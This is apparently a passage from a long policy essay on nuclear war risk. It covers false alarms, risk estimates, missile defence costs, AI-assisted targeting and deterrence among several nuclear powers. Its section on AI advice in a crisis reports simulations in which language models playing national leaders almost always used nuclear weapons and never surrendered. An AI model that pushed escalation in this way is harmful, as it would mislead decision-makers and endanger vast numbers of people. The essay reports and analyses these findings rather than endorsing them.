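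*Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* argues that nobody can be certain Arkhipov averted a nuclear war and that he never claimed to have, although the popular version has him saving the world with a lone vote. If Savitsky had fired, the torpedo would have hit American ships at sea, and Kennedy would still have had to choose a response. But both accounts are worrying, because a blocked stairway or a blinding light may have mattered as much as anyone's judgement. The submarine's communications were so poor that its officers followed the crisis through American public radio.

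The following month, British intelligence received a false warning in a spy's code. Chatham House's *12 Times We Came Close to Using Nuclear Weapons* (2016) describes how Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer working for Britain and the United States, had a code for an imminent Soviet attack: two phone calls, a minute apart, with three short breaths in each. The calls came after his arrest. Gervase Cowell, the head of British intelligence in Moscow, decided not to pass the warning on.

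Documents from the time record several American false alarms. On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, showed a massive Soviet missile attack because a training scenario had got into the live warning system. Fighters took off, and so did the president's emergency command aircraft, though he was not on board. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found no sign of an attack and called off the alert within minutes. In June 1980 a faulty computer chip caused more false warnings.

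On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system indicated that five American missiles were on their way. Relations were very bad, as the Soviet Union had shot down a Korean airliner a few weeks earlier. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, reported the alert as false because he expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles and the ground radars showed none. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had caused the alert. Most of what is known about his decision comes from his own interviews. Petrov could not launch anything, and his superiors had other sources of information. According to Podvig, their plans relied mainly on absorbing an attack before retaliating. Reporting a real attack would have made the night more dangerous, but there is little reason to think it would have led directly to war.

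The last well-known case came after the Cold War. On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a rocket to study the northern lights, and it looked like a submarine-launched missile on Russian radar. Norway had notified Russia in advance, but the notice had not reached the radar crew. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase, which connects the president to the military command, for the first time. It is less clear how seriously anyone considered retaliating against a single rocket at a time of good relations with the West.

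### Luck or good safeguards?

Researchers disagree about what these incidents show. *Too Close for Comfort* (Pelopidas and colleagues, 2014) concludes that the world has been lucky. *“On the brink”—really?* (Tertrais, 2017) reviews 37 alleged nuclear crises and 12 technical incidents and concludes that they ranged from "not-so-close" to "very distant". It finds that, with rare exceptions, the people in charge of the weapons were careful.

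Tertrais has a point, because in every false alarm described here somebody checked and caught the error. But Ellsberg's critical risk implies that an alarm is most dangerous when leaders already think an attack is fairly likely, and hardly any did in 1979 or 1995. The same radar picture in the last week of October 1962 would have been a much harder test of that checking.

*The Limits of Safety* (1993), by the political scientist Scott Sagan, gives a deeper reason for doubt. It builds on the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea that accidents are normal in systems that have complex interactions between their parts and leave operators little time to intervene. Sagan searched the records of the Cuban missile crisis and found incidents that nobody had planned for. On 25 October 1962, a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at an intruder on the fence, apparently a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm.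 At a base in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned the same alarm into an order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and an officer had to drive onto the runway to stop them. Three days later, radar operators in New Jersey reported a missile heading from Cuba to Florida because a test tape was running when a satellite came over the horizon.

NORAD made the same type of mistake 17 years later. Sagan's explanation is that organisations learn badly from accidents. They have reasons to hide them, they blame individual operators, and they add safety devices that complicate the system and create new ways for it to fail. Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) calls the debate between Waltz and Sagan an unfair fight, since Waltz has to be right every time and Sagan only once. That is a good reason to take accidents seriously, but it doesn't establish how often one would lead to war.

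### Did governments believe in mutual vulnerability?

Brendan Green's *The Revolution that Failed* (2020) argues that American leaders still wanted weapons for destroying Soviet forces after both sides could retaliate. They would have had little reason to want them if they had accepted mutual vulnerability as permanent. In the 1970s, when the stalemate was supposedly settled, they invested in more accurate missiles and in tracking Soviet submarines, and used arms control to steer the competition towards areas where American technology was stronger. Green and Austin Long also found that Soviet officials doubted whether their own forces and command system would survive an attack. Those doubts would help explain why the Soviet Union built Perimeter, the system for retaliating after the leadership was dead.

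Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue more generally in *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution* (2020) that a nuclear stalemate is hard to create and can be undone, because a determined rival can work on finding hidden forces. They conclude that it is rational to keep competing. *Rethinking the Bomb* (2019) similarly concludes that the leading theories fail to explain important American choices about nuclear weapons.

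A defender of the older theory can answer that all this competition was a waste. Military services wanted more weapons (Strategic Air Command asked for 10,000 missiles), and politicians did not like admitting that their country was defenceless. This is probably part of the explanation. But it implies that leaders misunderstood their own situation for forty years, and if they did, it is risky to count on them to understand it in a crisis.

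None of this evidence shows that either side came close to launching a deliberate disarming strike. A government could spend heavily on improving its odds in a first strike and still be far from wanting to launch one. Mutual vulnerability seems to have discouraged attacks much more than it discouraged building weapons.

### What 77 years without a nuclear war can prove

Suppose the annual risk of nuclear war, r, is constant and each year is independent. The chance of 77 years without a nuclear war is then (1 − r)^77, which equals 5 percent when r is 3.8 percent. The rule of three, a common shortcut that divides three by the number of years without an event, gives 3.9 percent. Any higher annual risk would have made 77 years without a nuclear war less than 5 percent likely, so 3.9 percent is an upper bound at 95 percent confidence.

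The chance of at least one war over T years is 1 − (1 − r)^T.

| Annual risk | Chance of 77 years without a war | Chance of a war within 100 years | Chance of a war within 1,000 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3.9% | 5% | 98% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 46% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 93% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 1% | 10% |

The absence of nuclear war so far rules out very high annual risks but barely separates the lower ones. It is only about twice as likely at an annual risk of 0.1 percent as at 1 percent, yet over a century the lower risk gives a one-in-ten chance of war and the higher one makes war more likely than not. Mueller's summary in Foreign Affairs (2018), that "Either we are the luckiest people in history or the risks have been overstated", therefore leaves out an important possibility, that the risk could be substantial without our having been exceptionally lucky. At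 1 percent a year, the chance of surviving this long is about even.

The assumption of constant risk is false. If Kennedy's guess was right and every other year was safe, the average would be about 0.5 percent a year, with nearly all of the danger concentrated in two weeks. A selection effect also makes the peaceful record less informative. If a war would have killed everyone, anyone looking back would see no such war, however dangerous the past was. How much to correct for this is disputed, and it matters less for smaller wars, which leave many people alive to record them.

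### Estimates and forecasts

Some researchers break the risk into steps. In a 2008 estimate, the engineer Martin Hellman counted three events in 50 years, or 6 percent a year, that could have led to a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis. He assumed that a third of such events would lead to one. He then gave a 10 to 50 percent chance to each of two further steps, from crisis to the first use of a nuclear weapon and from first use to full-scale war. Multiplying these figures gives an annual risk of full-scale war of 0.02 to 0.5 percent. This 25-fold range comes entirely from the last two steps, for which there are no data.

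In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 "superforecasters", people with an unusually accurate record in forecasting tournaments, how likely nuclear weapons were to kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period before 2045. The median expert answered 5 percent and the median superforecaster 1 percent. Participants typically spent about nine hours on the two surveys and wrote thousands of words of reasoning. Those with lower estimates often cited the long success of deterrence, so their forecasts depend partly on a disputed interpretation of the past.

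The table also includes earlier surveys that Williams and colleagues collected. The annual rates for 2024 come from spreading the median evenly over the years to 2045.

| Who and when | Event | Median | Rate per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 11 nuclear experts, 1997 | Use in combat by 2047 | 29% | 0.68% |
| 79 security experts, 2005 | Nuclear attack within 10 years | 20% | 2.2% |
| 12 domain experts, 2022 | Population falls by a tenth or more by 2100 | 8% | 0.11% |
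| 88 superforecasters, 2022 | Same | 4% | 0.05% |
| 110 nuclear experts, 2024 | More than 10 million deaths by 2045 | 5% | 0.25% |
| 41 superforecasters, 2024 | Same | 1% | 0.05% |

The rates are not directly comparable, because a single bomb and the death of a tenth of humanity are very different events. The attack that the 2005 group gave a one-in-five chance did not happen, but that was the likely outcome even if the forecast was correct. Newer publications often reuse older estimates. For example, a Lancet commission on threats to health published its report in October 2026, but its extinction odds come from the 2022 tournament, according to *Is The World Ending?* (Anderson, 2026).

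Superforecasters have shown their skill mostly on questions that resolve within six months and provide plenty of feedback. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) tested how closely forecasts of nuclear escalation agree. In three workshops, 36 experts and forecasters read about crises set in 2029, each starting with 25 deaths, and estimated the chance of each step of escalation up to a nuclear attack on an American state. For one crisis involving China, their estimates differed by twenty orders of magnitude. If that crisis happened once a second, one participant's estimates implied an all-out nuclear war after about 11 seconds, while another's implied a wait of more than 2,000 times the age of the universe. Participants with more expertise were neither more nor less worried than the others.

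Governments act on such numbers anyway. The Carnegie Endowment cites a report that in autumn 2022 American intelligence put the chance of Russia using tactical nuclear weapons at 50 percent if Ukraine encircled Russian troops in Kherson. Bunn gives the same figure for a threat to Crimea. The estimate apparently prompted a diplomatic campaign to warn Moscow. Russia withdrew its troops from the city before Ukraine could surround them, so the estimate was never tested.

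## Can missile defence, sensors or AI end mutual vulnerability?

A nuclear power could escape retaliation by destroying its rival's weapons before launch, stopping them in flight, or both. Striking first makes an imperfect defence much more useful. A defence that stopped 90 percent of Russia's 1,796 deployed warheads would still let about 180 through. If a first strike had already destroyed 90 percent of the force, the same defence would let through about 18. Those 18 would still cause a catastrophe, but a leader who was sure an attack was coming might prefer striking first to waiting.

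### Finding and destroying the weapons

States protect nuclear weapons mainly by hardening them or hiding them. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that the computer revolution has undercut both methods. Accurate warheads can destroy hardened sites, and better remote sensing can find hidden weapons.

Against a silo, accuracy matters more than explosive power. The distance at which a bomb produces a given blast pressure grows only with the cube root of its yield, so halving a warhead's miss distance has the same effect as making it eight times as powerful. Lieber and Press estimated that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985, and that the larger type of submarine warhead had about an 80 percent chance by 2017. If the United States fired two warheads at each of 200 silos, about 166 silos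 would survive at the 1985 rate and 8 at the 2017 rate.

China has built about 320 new silos anyway. This makes some sense, because attacking each with two warheads would use 640 of the 1,770 that the United States has deployed. China could also launch the missiles before the warheads arrived, but its safety would then depend on its warning system never being wrong.

Mobile missiles become harder to hit as the delay between sighting and strike grows. If a satellite spots a launcher that can drive at 40 km an hour, and a warhead arrives half an hour later, the launcher could be anywhere within 20 km. If each warhead destroys vehicles within 5 km, the attacker needs about 16 of them to cover that area. With a 15-minute delay, the attacker needs about four. These figures are illustrative, and a launcher that has to stay on roads is easier to hit, but they show why frequent images matter so much.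 Lieber and Press used North Korea as their main example, but Russia is about 140 times larger and China about 80 times.

Submarines remain the hardest target. Sea water blocks radar and light within a short distance, so hunters rely mostly on sound, and modern submarines are very quiet. Small fleets are more vulnerable, however. Britain and France each normally keep only one or two missile submarines at sea, so a rival that could follow one boat might be following the entire force on patrol.

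Critics of Lieber and Press pointed out in a letter that the American Physical Society published in 2018 that hiders also improve, that electronic warfare can disrupt sensor networks, and that nobody had compared progress on the two sides. This is a fair objection. An attacker also needs to find nearly everything at once. If it has a 95 percent chance of finding each of 100 launchers, and the chances are independent, it will miss about five on average, and its chance of finding them all is 0.6 percent. Assuming independence understates the attacker's chance of finding them all, though, since a method that finds one submarine might find all of them.

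A vulnerable arsenal can still deter. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, a 2023 symposium chapter, describes the optimists' view that even a small probability of retaliation has a large effect. The first-strike inequality implies the same. The greater danger may come during a conventional war. In *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict* (2016), Lieber and Press argued that deterring nuclear use in such wars will be much harder than most analysts believe. A state that is losing and thinks its enemy is finding its missiles one by one has a reason to use them early.

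### Stopping missiles in flight

A defender can try to intercept an intercontinental missile in any of three phases of flight. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) gives how long each phase lasts for a missile fired from North Korea at the United States.

A missile's boost phase, when its engines are burning, lasts three to five minutes. This is the best time to intercept it, because it is bright, relatively slow and still carrying all its warheads. But the interceptor has to be close enough to reach it in that time, and launch sites are usually deep inside the enemy's territory.

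The midcourse phase, when the warheads coast through space, lasts 20 to 30 minutes. This gives the defender more time, but the warheads are harder to pick out. With no air to slow down light objects, a balloon shaped like a warhead follows the same path as a real one. The only system now defending the continental United States from these missiles works in this phase, using interceptors in Alaska and California. The society expects the system's capabilities to remain low for the next 15 years.

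The terminal phase begins when the warhead re-enters the atmosphere, which strips away light decoys. It lasts less than a minute, so interceptors must be very near what they protect. This could work for a missile field or a command post, but defending every American city this way would take an enormous number of batteries.

Israel's Iron Dome reportedly stops 80 to 90 percent of the short-range rockets it engages. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Golden Dome: A Scientific Assessment* argues that this record is not evidence that a defence against intercontinental missiles would work. A defence against nuclear warheads must also be much more reliable. A system with a 90 percent chance of stopping each warhead would have only a 35 percent chance of stopping ten out of ten, and the assessment estimates that a single warhead that got through could kill a million people.

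### Why space-based interceptors must be so numerous

Interceptors in orbit can get close to a launch site, but no satellite in low orbit stays above it. In *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, Lair, Lewis and Stein (2026) calculate how many interceptors would be needed, adapting a method that Gregory Canavan and Edward Teller published in 1990.

One example is a group of four North Korean missiles whose engines burn for only 100 seconds, less time than those of any missile North Korea is known to have. If the defender takes 30 seconds to detect the launch and fire, an interceptor has 70 seconds left. At 4 km per second, it can reach a missile about 280 km away. The satellite carrying it orbits at nearly 8 km per second, so it is within that distance of the launch site for little more than a minute. Each orbit takes an hour and a half, and by the time the satellite returns, the Earth's rotation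 has carried the launch site away from its path.

Satellites whose orbits reach as far north as North Korea pass over about two-thirds of the Earth's surface. That area is about 1,400 times as large as the circle one interceptor can cover. On average, then, about 1,400 interceptors must be in orbit for one to be in range, and about 5,600 for four missiles launched together. The general formula is

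N = 4nR² sin L / r²,

where n is the number of missiles, R is the Earth's radius, L is the highest latitude to be covered and r is the interceptor's reach. The reach is roughly the interceptor's speed multiplied by the time it has left, plus the radius of the launch area.

Under this formula, the constellation grows in proportion to the number of missiles and quadruples if the reach is halved. The American Physical Society's estimates, which use a more detailed method, show both effects. They compare two North Korean missiles, the liquid-fuelled Hwasong-15, which burns for 289 seconds, and the solid-fuelled Hwasong-18, which burns for about 170.

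| Missiles launched together | Interceptors needed with no time to decide | Interceptors needed with 30 seconds to decide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One Hwasong-15 | 400 | 500 |
| Four Hwasong-15s | 1,600 | 2,200 |
| Ten Hwasong-15s | 4,000 | 5,500 |
| One Hwasong-18 | 1,600 | 3,600 |
| Ten Hwasong-18s | 16,000 | 36,000 |

The estimates assume that every interceptor works, and they leave out Alaska and some northern cities. "No time to decide" means that the system fires almost automatically once it calculates the missile's path. In the last row, allowing thirty seconds for a person to judge whether a launch is real would require another 20,000 interceptors. Designers therefore have a strong incentive to take people out of the decision, but a system without them might fire at a peaceful space launch.

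The number of interceptors needed can depend more on how long the missiles' engines burn than on how many missiles are launched. Lair and colleagues estimate that 2,646 interceptors could engage 34 of Russia's Sarmat missiles, while engaging four fast-burning North Korean missiles would take more than twice as many. But the Sarmat estimate allows interception up to 100 seconds after the engines stop, and by then a Sarmat could have released most of its warheads.

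### What it would cost

The US Congressional Budget Office estimated that a national missile defence would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. According to TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*, $743 billion of that would go on 7,800 space-based interceptors, enough to engage ten missiles at once with two shots each. Air drag would pull the interceptors down from their low orbits in about five years, so keeping 7,800 in place for 20 years would take roughly 30,000 in total.

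Space-based interceptors would be expensive even if launches were cheap. CBO assumed a launch price of $500 per kilogram, well below today's, and launch made up less than 5 percent of the interceptors' cost. Most of the cost was the satellites, at an average of $22 million each. Lair and colleagues deliberately assumed a very low price of $1.3 million per satellite before launch, but still found that covering the densest of China's silo fields, with 110 silos, would take 27,319 interceptors and about $118 billion, plus $24 billion a year for replacements. At CBO's average price, the same constellation would cost about $600 billion.

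An attacker's costs are far lower than the defender's. The American Physical Society estimated that adding one missile to a salvo costs the attacker about $20 million and forces the defender to spend about 1,000 times as much. That ratio relies on old launch and hardware prices, but even if the defender's true cost were a tenth of the estimate, it would still be 100 times the attacker's. Other estimates of the whole system's cost depend mostly on how much of it is in space. Todd Harrison of the American Enterprise Institute has estimated $250 billion to $2.4 trillion, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says*.

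### Golden Dome in late 2026

In January 2025 President Trump ordered a defence, now called Golden Dome, against missiles from "peer, near-peer, and rogue adversaries", which include Russia and China. The plan is now more modest. In September 2026 General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, said its priority was defending against an attack by a rogue state or a "coercive decapitation", meaning a surprise strike on the country's leaders. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that the first stage, due in 2028, will mostly connect existing systems. A second stage, due in 2035, is to add new technologies such as directed-energy weapons.

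The part of Golden Dome that defends leaders would strengthen the American second strike, because a president who survives a surprise attack can order retaliation. It would not protect the population from a Russian second strike. The Soviet Union built Perimeter because it also feared that a surprise attack would kill its leaders before they could order retaliation.

The space-based interceptors are still at an early stage. By August 2026, twelve contractors had passed the first of four milestones through ground tests of components and designs. Flight tests begin in 2027, and each team that passes the next milestone will receive $126 million. The Space Force has not yet decided whether a full constellation is feasible.

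Money may be the more immediate obstacle. DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) reports that the programme has committed all the funds it received for 2026, which came from nearly $25 billion that Congress approved in 2025. For 2027 the Pentagon requested $398 million through the regular budget and $17.1 billion through a special budget bill, but the Senate majority leader has indicated that the bill is unlikely to pass. In November Senate appropriators proposed adding $9.4 billion to the regular budget instead, and demanded an independent cost estimate. Guetlein puts the cost at $185 billion, less than a sixth of CBO's figure. The two estimates cover different periods and probably different systems, and outsiders cannot reconcile them because the Pentagon has refused to brief CBO on the design.

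### How Russia and China can respond

Russia and China could overwhelm CBO's hypothetical system with the missiles they already have, but CBO notes that they might build more to be sure of keeping that ability. A weak defence can cause an arms race in this way because new missiles take a decade or more to develop, so planners on the other side have to prepare for what the defence might become.

Soviet experts worked out an "asymmetric response" to President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative in the 1980s, and Lair and colleagues report that Chinese officials have said they would do much the same. The simplest measure is to add warheads, or cheap unarmed missiles to draw fire. A more efficient one is to use engines that finish burning sooner. The physicist Richard Garwin argued in 1990 that a solid-fuelled missile could finish burning in 100 seconds if it were only 5 percent heavier. Russia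 has also tested a design in which each warhead has its own small manoeuvring stage, so one interceptor can no longer destroy a whole cluster after the engines stop. Russia and China could also attack the interceptors.

Other weapons can avoid the defence. Russia's Sarmat missile, which had only its second successful test in May 2026, has the range to approach the United States over the South Pole, away from most American radars. Hypersonic gliders fly lower than ballistic warheads and can turn. Poseidon, a Russian nuclear-powered torpedo, stays underwater. Russia began several of these projects after the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and cancelling Golden Dome would not remove the weapons once they exist.

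### The case for a limited defence

Supporters of missile defence answer that it can be useful without stopping everything. An essay in the American Foreign Policy Council's *Defense Dossier* (2025) calls space-based defence necessary. General Chance Saltzman, then head of the US Space Force, said in an interview that a government has a responsibility to protect its citizens from such threats and that rivals were already investing heavily in them.

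The best strategic argument for missile defence is that it could discourage small attacks. A state that wants to frighten the United States out of a regional war might fire one or two missiles and hope that the American president would hesitate to retaliate massively. Against a defence that stops three missiles out of four, a single missile would probably fail and still invite retaliation. The attacker would have to fire many more to be confident of a hit, and a larger attack is much harder to pass off as a warning.

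A defence would also make American promises to allies more believable. In the brinkmanship example, halving the expected damage from a nuclear war raises the largest risk worth running from 9.5 percent to 18 percent. North Korea would then have more reason to back down. But the United States would also run greater risks in a crisis, even if North Korea did not back down. If the defence worked less well than the United States expected, taking those risks would have been a mistake.

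On balance, a small defence against North Korea is compatible with mutual vulnerability between the United States and Russia, as long as Russia believes it will stay small. A defence sized for a few dozen missiles would look much more threatening to China, because China's arsenal is much smaller than Russia's and only part of it would survive a first strike.

### Could AI find the hidden forces?

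AI can search satellite images, radio signals and underwater sound much faster than human analysts can. But targets are so rare among the objects it examines that even a low error rate can produce more false detections than correct ones. If a system checks 100,000 large vehicles to find 100 missile launchers, recognises 99 percent of the launchers and wrongly flags 1 percent of the other vehicles, it will produce 99 correct detections and about 1,000 false ones. Repeated observations would reduce the errors, but the owner of the launchers can add decoys and change its routines.

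Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, thinks AI may help those hiding nuclear forces more than those searching for them. His *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023) argues that states could use AI to deceive enemy sensors and the software that interprets them, increasing uncertainty in war. *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* (2025), by Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, similarly argues that even a very capable AI would have trouble giving leaders the near-certainty that a disarming strike requires, partly because nobody could rehearse such a strike realistically.

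Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang are more worried. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they argue that an AI far beyond human ability could overturn the balance of power, including nuclear deterrence. The two sides disagree largely because they have different kinds of AI in mind. Software that interprets existing sensors better is limited by what those sensors record, so it cannot recover a sound that never reached a microphone. An AI that invented new sensors might overcome this limit, although someone would still have to build them and place them across an ocean.

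Even if the technology fails, believing that it works can do harm. In an earlier RAND study, *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018), Geist and Andrew Lohn warned that a state might take dangerous steps because it thought its forces had become visible, such as putting them on higher alert or planning to launch on warning.

### AI advice in a crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three language models play opposing leaders in simulated nuclear crises. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in about 95 percent of the games, and no model ever surrendered. Threats led the other side to escalate more often than to give way. However, the *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark* (2025), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, found that some models recommended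 escalation much more readily than others.

Both studies tested models that are now outdated, and a model playing a game may behave differently from one advising a president. Still, a government that relied on such advice would depend on tendencies in the model that it could not easily check. Two governments using similar models might also make the same mistake at the same time.

AI can also help in a crisis. Software could check a warning against raw satellite and radar data in seconds, a check that took officers at NORAD several minutes in 1979. This would make a crisis safer if leaders used the saved time to think, but not if a rival's faster systems pushed them to decide sooner.

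In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Two years later, after Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, which would cover far more than nuclear launches. But Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026) reports that none of the written statements released after the talks included the agreement. Without a text, nobody can tell whether an officer approving a machine's recommendation would count as involvement, and neither side can check what happens in the other's command posts.

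### A decisive lead in AI

One state might get so far ahead in AI that its rival's arsenal no longer deterred it. *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), by Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND, includes the sudden appearance of a decisive "wonder weapon" among the dangers. To end mutual vulnerability, such a weapon would have to disable nearly every missile and submarine, or stop nearly every warhead. A cyberattack on the command system could be the fastest way to do this, because it would not require thousands of satellites. But the attacker would find it hard to rely on, since submarine crews may have orders for what to do if they lose contact, and a single missed submarine could destroy several of the attacker's cities.

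A race to general AI, meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, may lack the second strike that steadies a nuclear standoff. In Tan's model of the race, holding back does not spare a state from disaster, and the winner takes nearly everything, which leaves the loser no way to punish it. Tan contrasts this with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which restraint is stable if the expected harm from losing control of the AI exceeds the advantage of being first. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" as a substitute for the second strike. Each state would deter a rival's bid for dominance by threatening to sabotage its AI projects with cyberattacks or, if necessary, strikes on data centres. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND object in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025) that the analogy with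 nuclear deterrence is weak, because this threat is to attack before the rival succeeds, which could encourage preventive war. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), doubt that states could see a rival's progress clearly enough, agree on what would justify an attack, or set a project back for long. Tan's starting assumption is also open to question while nuclear arsenals survive, because a state that lost the race but still had submarines at sea could destroy the winner's cities. The winner could not take everything until it could find those submarines.

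## What changes when there are more than two nuclear powers?

Schelling's game of waiting and attacking has two players, so each has only one rival to worry about. With three players, deterrence can fail even if it works within every pair, because a state that can deter either rival alone may be too weak to deter one after fighting the other. Arming against both rivals may also frighten each of them.

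The mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson found this effect in a model of arms races, published in *Arms and Insecurity* (1960). In a simplified version, each state wants 100 weapons for its own purposes, plus 60 for every 100 that its rivals have in total. Two such states stop building at 250 each, because 100 plus 60 percent of 250 is 250. Three such states never stop, because when each has 250, its rivals have 500 in total and it wants 400. Once each has 400, its rivals have 800 and it wants 580.

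### Counting the pairs

A dyad is a pair of nuclear-armed powers, each of which may have to deter the other. A group of n powers contains n(n − 1)/2 dyads, because each power has n − 1 possible rivals and multiplying by n counts every pair twice. A tenth nuclear state would add nine dyads.

Suppose every dyad had an independent 0.1 percent chance of nuclear war each year. Compounding that risk over a century gives these results:

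| Nuclear powers | Dyads | Chance of at least one nuclear war in 100 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 10% |
| 3 | 3 | 26% |
| 5 | 10 | 63% |
| 9 | 36 | 97% |

The last figure greatly overstates the danger, because many of the 36 pairs are not hostile. Britain and France are allies, and Israel and North Korea have little to fight about. If the United States, Britain and France count as one side, five pairs are clearly hostile: that side against each of Russia, China and North Korea, and India against each of Pakistan and China. Counting only those five pairs lowers the figure to 39 percent.

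The risks are not independent either. If wars tend to break out together, the chance of at least one is lower than the table shows. In the extreme case, where any nuclear war sets off all the others, the chance falls back to 10 percent, but the war would involve every nuclear power.

### How third parties change the calculation

Alliances are one way a war between two nuclear powers could spread to others. According to To Vima's *New Nuclear Arms Race Pits U.S. Against Both Russia and China*, American and NATO commanders think a war over Taiwan would probably lead Russia to attack one or more NATO members, and might lead North Korea to invade South Korea. They call this the simultaneity problem. Moscow and Beijing would not need a shared plan, since Russia might see an opportunity while American forces were busy in the Pacific.

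A nuclear power may also hold back from attacking a rival because a third power would gain from the war. Suppose three powers have 1,000 warheads each, and one uses 800 to destroy 600 of a rival's. Before anyone retaliates, the attacker has 200 left, the victim has 400 and the bystander still has 1,000, so the attack has made the bystander the strongest of the three. Hudson Institute's *The New Nuclear Age* accepts this argument but points out that it fails in a crisis. A state that expects an attack must either strike first or be struck, and if it waits, it may lose most of its arsenal and still have to face the bystander.

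More powers also make it harder to tell who attacked. In the first-strike formula, a strike with a 10 percent chance of success needed a prize of 910 to justify it. If the victim has only a 30 percent chance of identifying the attacker, and otherwise does nothing, the required prize falls to 280. If the victim retaliates against the wrong state, it starts a second war with an opponent whose arsenal is intact. Early-warning satellites can detect which silo a missile came from, so the problem is most serious for submarine missiles, smuggled bombs and cyberattacks on command systems.

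### Three-way duels

Air University's *The Problem with Three* proposes the "truel", a gunfight among three people, as the closest model of deterrence with several nuclear powers. In a truel, unlike in a duel, the worst shot may have the best chance of winning.

Amengual and Toral give an example in *Truels, or the survival of the weakest* with three players who hit their targets 100, 80 and 50 percent of the time. The next shooter is chosen at random, and the game continues until one player is left. Each player does best by aiming at the stronger of their two opponents, so the best shooter aims at the second best, and the other two aim at the best.

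The perfect shot is the first to die in 57 percent of games, and the 50 percent shot then wins the duel against the 80 percent shot 38 percent of the time. In the other 43 percent of games, the 80 percent shot dies first, and the 50 percent shot has a one-in-three chance against the perfect shot. Overall, the 50 percent shot survives in 36 percent of games, the 80 percent shot in 35 percent and the perfect shot in 29 percent. With more players, the best shot does even worse because everyone else aims at them.

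The order of firing matters too. If the players take turns, starting with the worst shot, that player sometimes does best by missing on purpose and letting the other two fight. *Quantum two and three person duels* explains that if all three are perfect shots, nobody wants to fire first, because whoever kills one opponent becomes the target of the other.

The truel explains why a weaker power might welcome a quarrel between two stronger ones, and why the strongest might find its rivals cooperating against it. But it is a poor model of mutually assured destruction, because a player who has been shot cannot shoot back, as a country with a secure second strike could. The truel also assumes that each player wants to be the only survivor. If the players cared only about staying alive, all three could keep missing on purpose forever. The model fits best where arsenals are vulnerable and at least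 one government wants its rivals gone.

### The parity problem

The United States and Russia based their arms agreements on parity, meaning arsenals of about the same size. Three powers can all have parity with each other, but they cannot all have parity with their two rivals combined. If A has at least as many weapons as B and C together, and B has at least as many as A and C together, adding the two conditions shows that C must have none.

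The 2022 Hudson Institute essay applies this to China's build-up. Suppose the United States, Russia and China each deploy 1,550 warheads, and the United States needs 400 left after a surprise attack to deter one rival. If China attacks and the United States fires those 400 in reply, it has none left to deter Russia. To deter both, the United States would need 800 surviving warheads and so, arguably, an arsenal of 3,100. Russia could make the same argument, and neither Russia nor China would be likely to accept an American force twice the size of its own.

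This example probably exaggerates how many warheads the United States needs. The Pentagon estimated in the 1960s that 200 delivered one-megaton warheads were enough for assured destruction, so 400 surviving warheads divided between two attackers could still ruin both. Modern American warheads are mostly less powerful and some would fail to arrive, but the margin is large. The number of surviving warheads also need not rise in proportion to the arsenal, because submarines at sea survive however many silos the enemy destroys. The essay acknowledges this but notes that submarines have to return to port.

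Parity matters much less if each power wants only a minimum force that can survive an attack. A rival's extra warheads then require no response unless they threaten that force. In Richardson's example, the 60 weapons that each state adds for every 100 on the other side would fall towards zero, and three states could stop building as easily as two. Counterforce targeting raises this number, because a state that aims two warheads at every enemy silo needs 200 more warheads for every 100 silos its rivals build.

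In *Optimal Deterrence*, Acton blames the danger of a three-way arms race on counterforce targeting, the practice of aiming at adversaries' nuclear forces. Acton argues that the existing American arsenal can already inflict unacceptable damage on any combination of adversaries, and that the United States should instead aim only at conventional forces and the industry that supports them.

### What the United States is deciding

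American officials have moved some way from that position since 2023. That June, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that the United States did not need to outnumber its competitors combined. Glaser, Acton and Fetter (2023), in *The U.S. Nuclear Arsenal Can Deter Both China and Russia*, singled this out as the most notable part of his speech. In March 2026 Robert Kadlec, the Pentagon official responsible for nuclear deterrence policy, told Congress that deterring China and Russia at the same time was "the central, organizing challenge for our defense strategy today" (reprinted in the National Institute for Public Policy's *Documentation*, 2026). He also announced a review of whether planned forces are sufficient, according to the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Review to Assess Strategic Numbers*.

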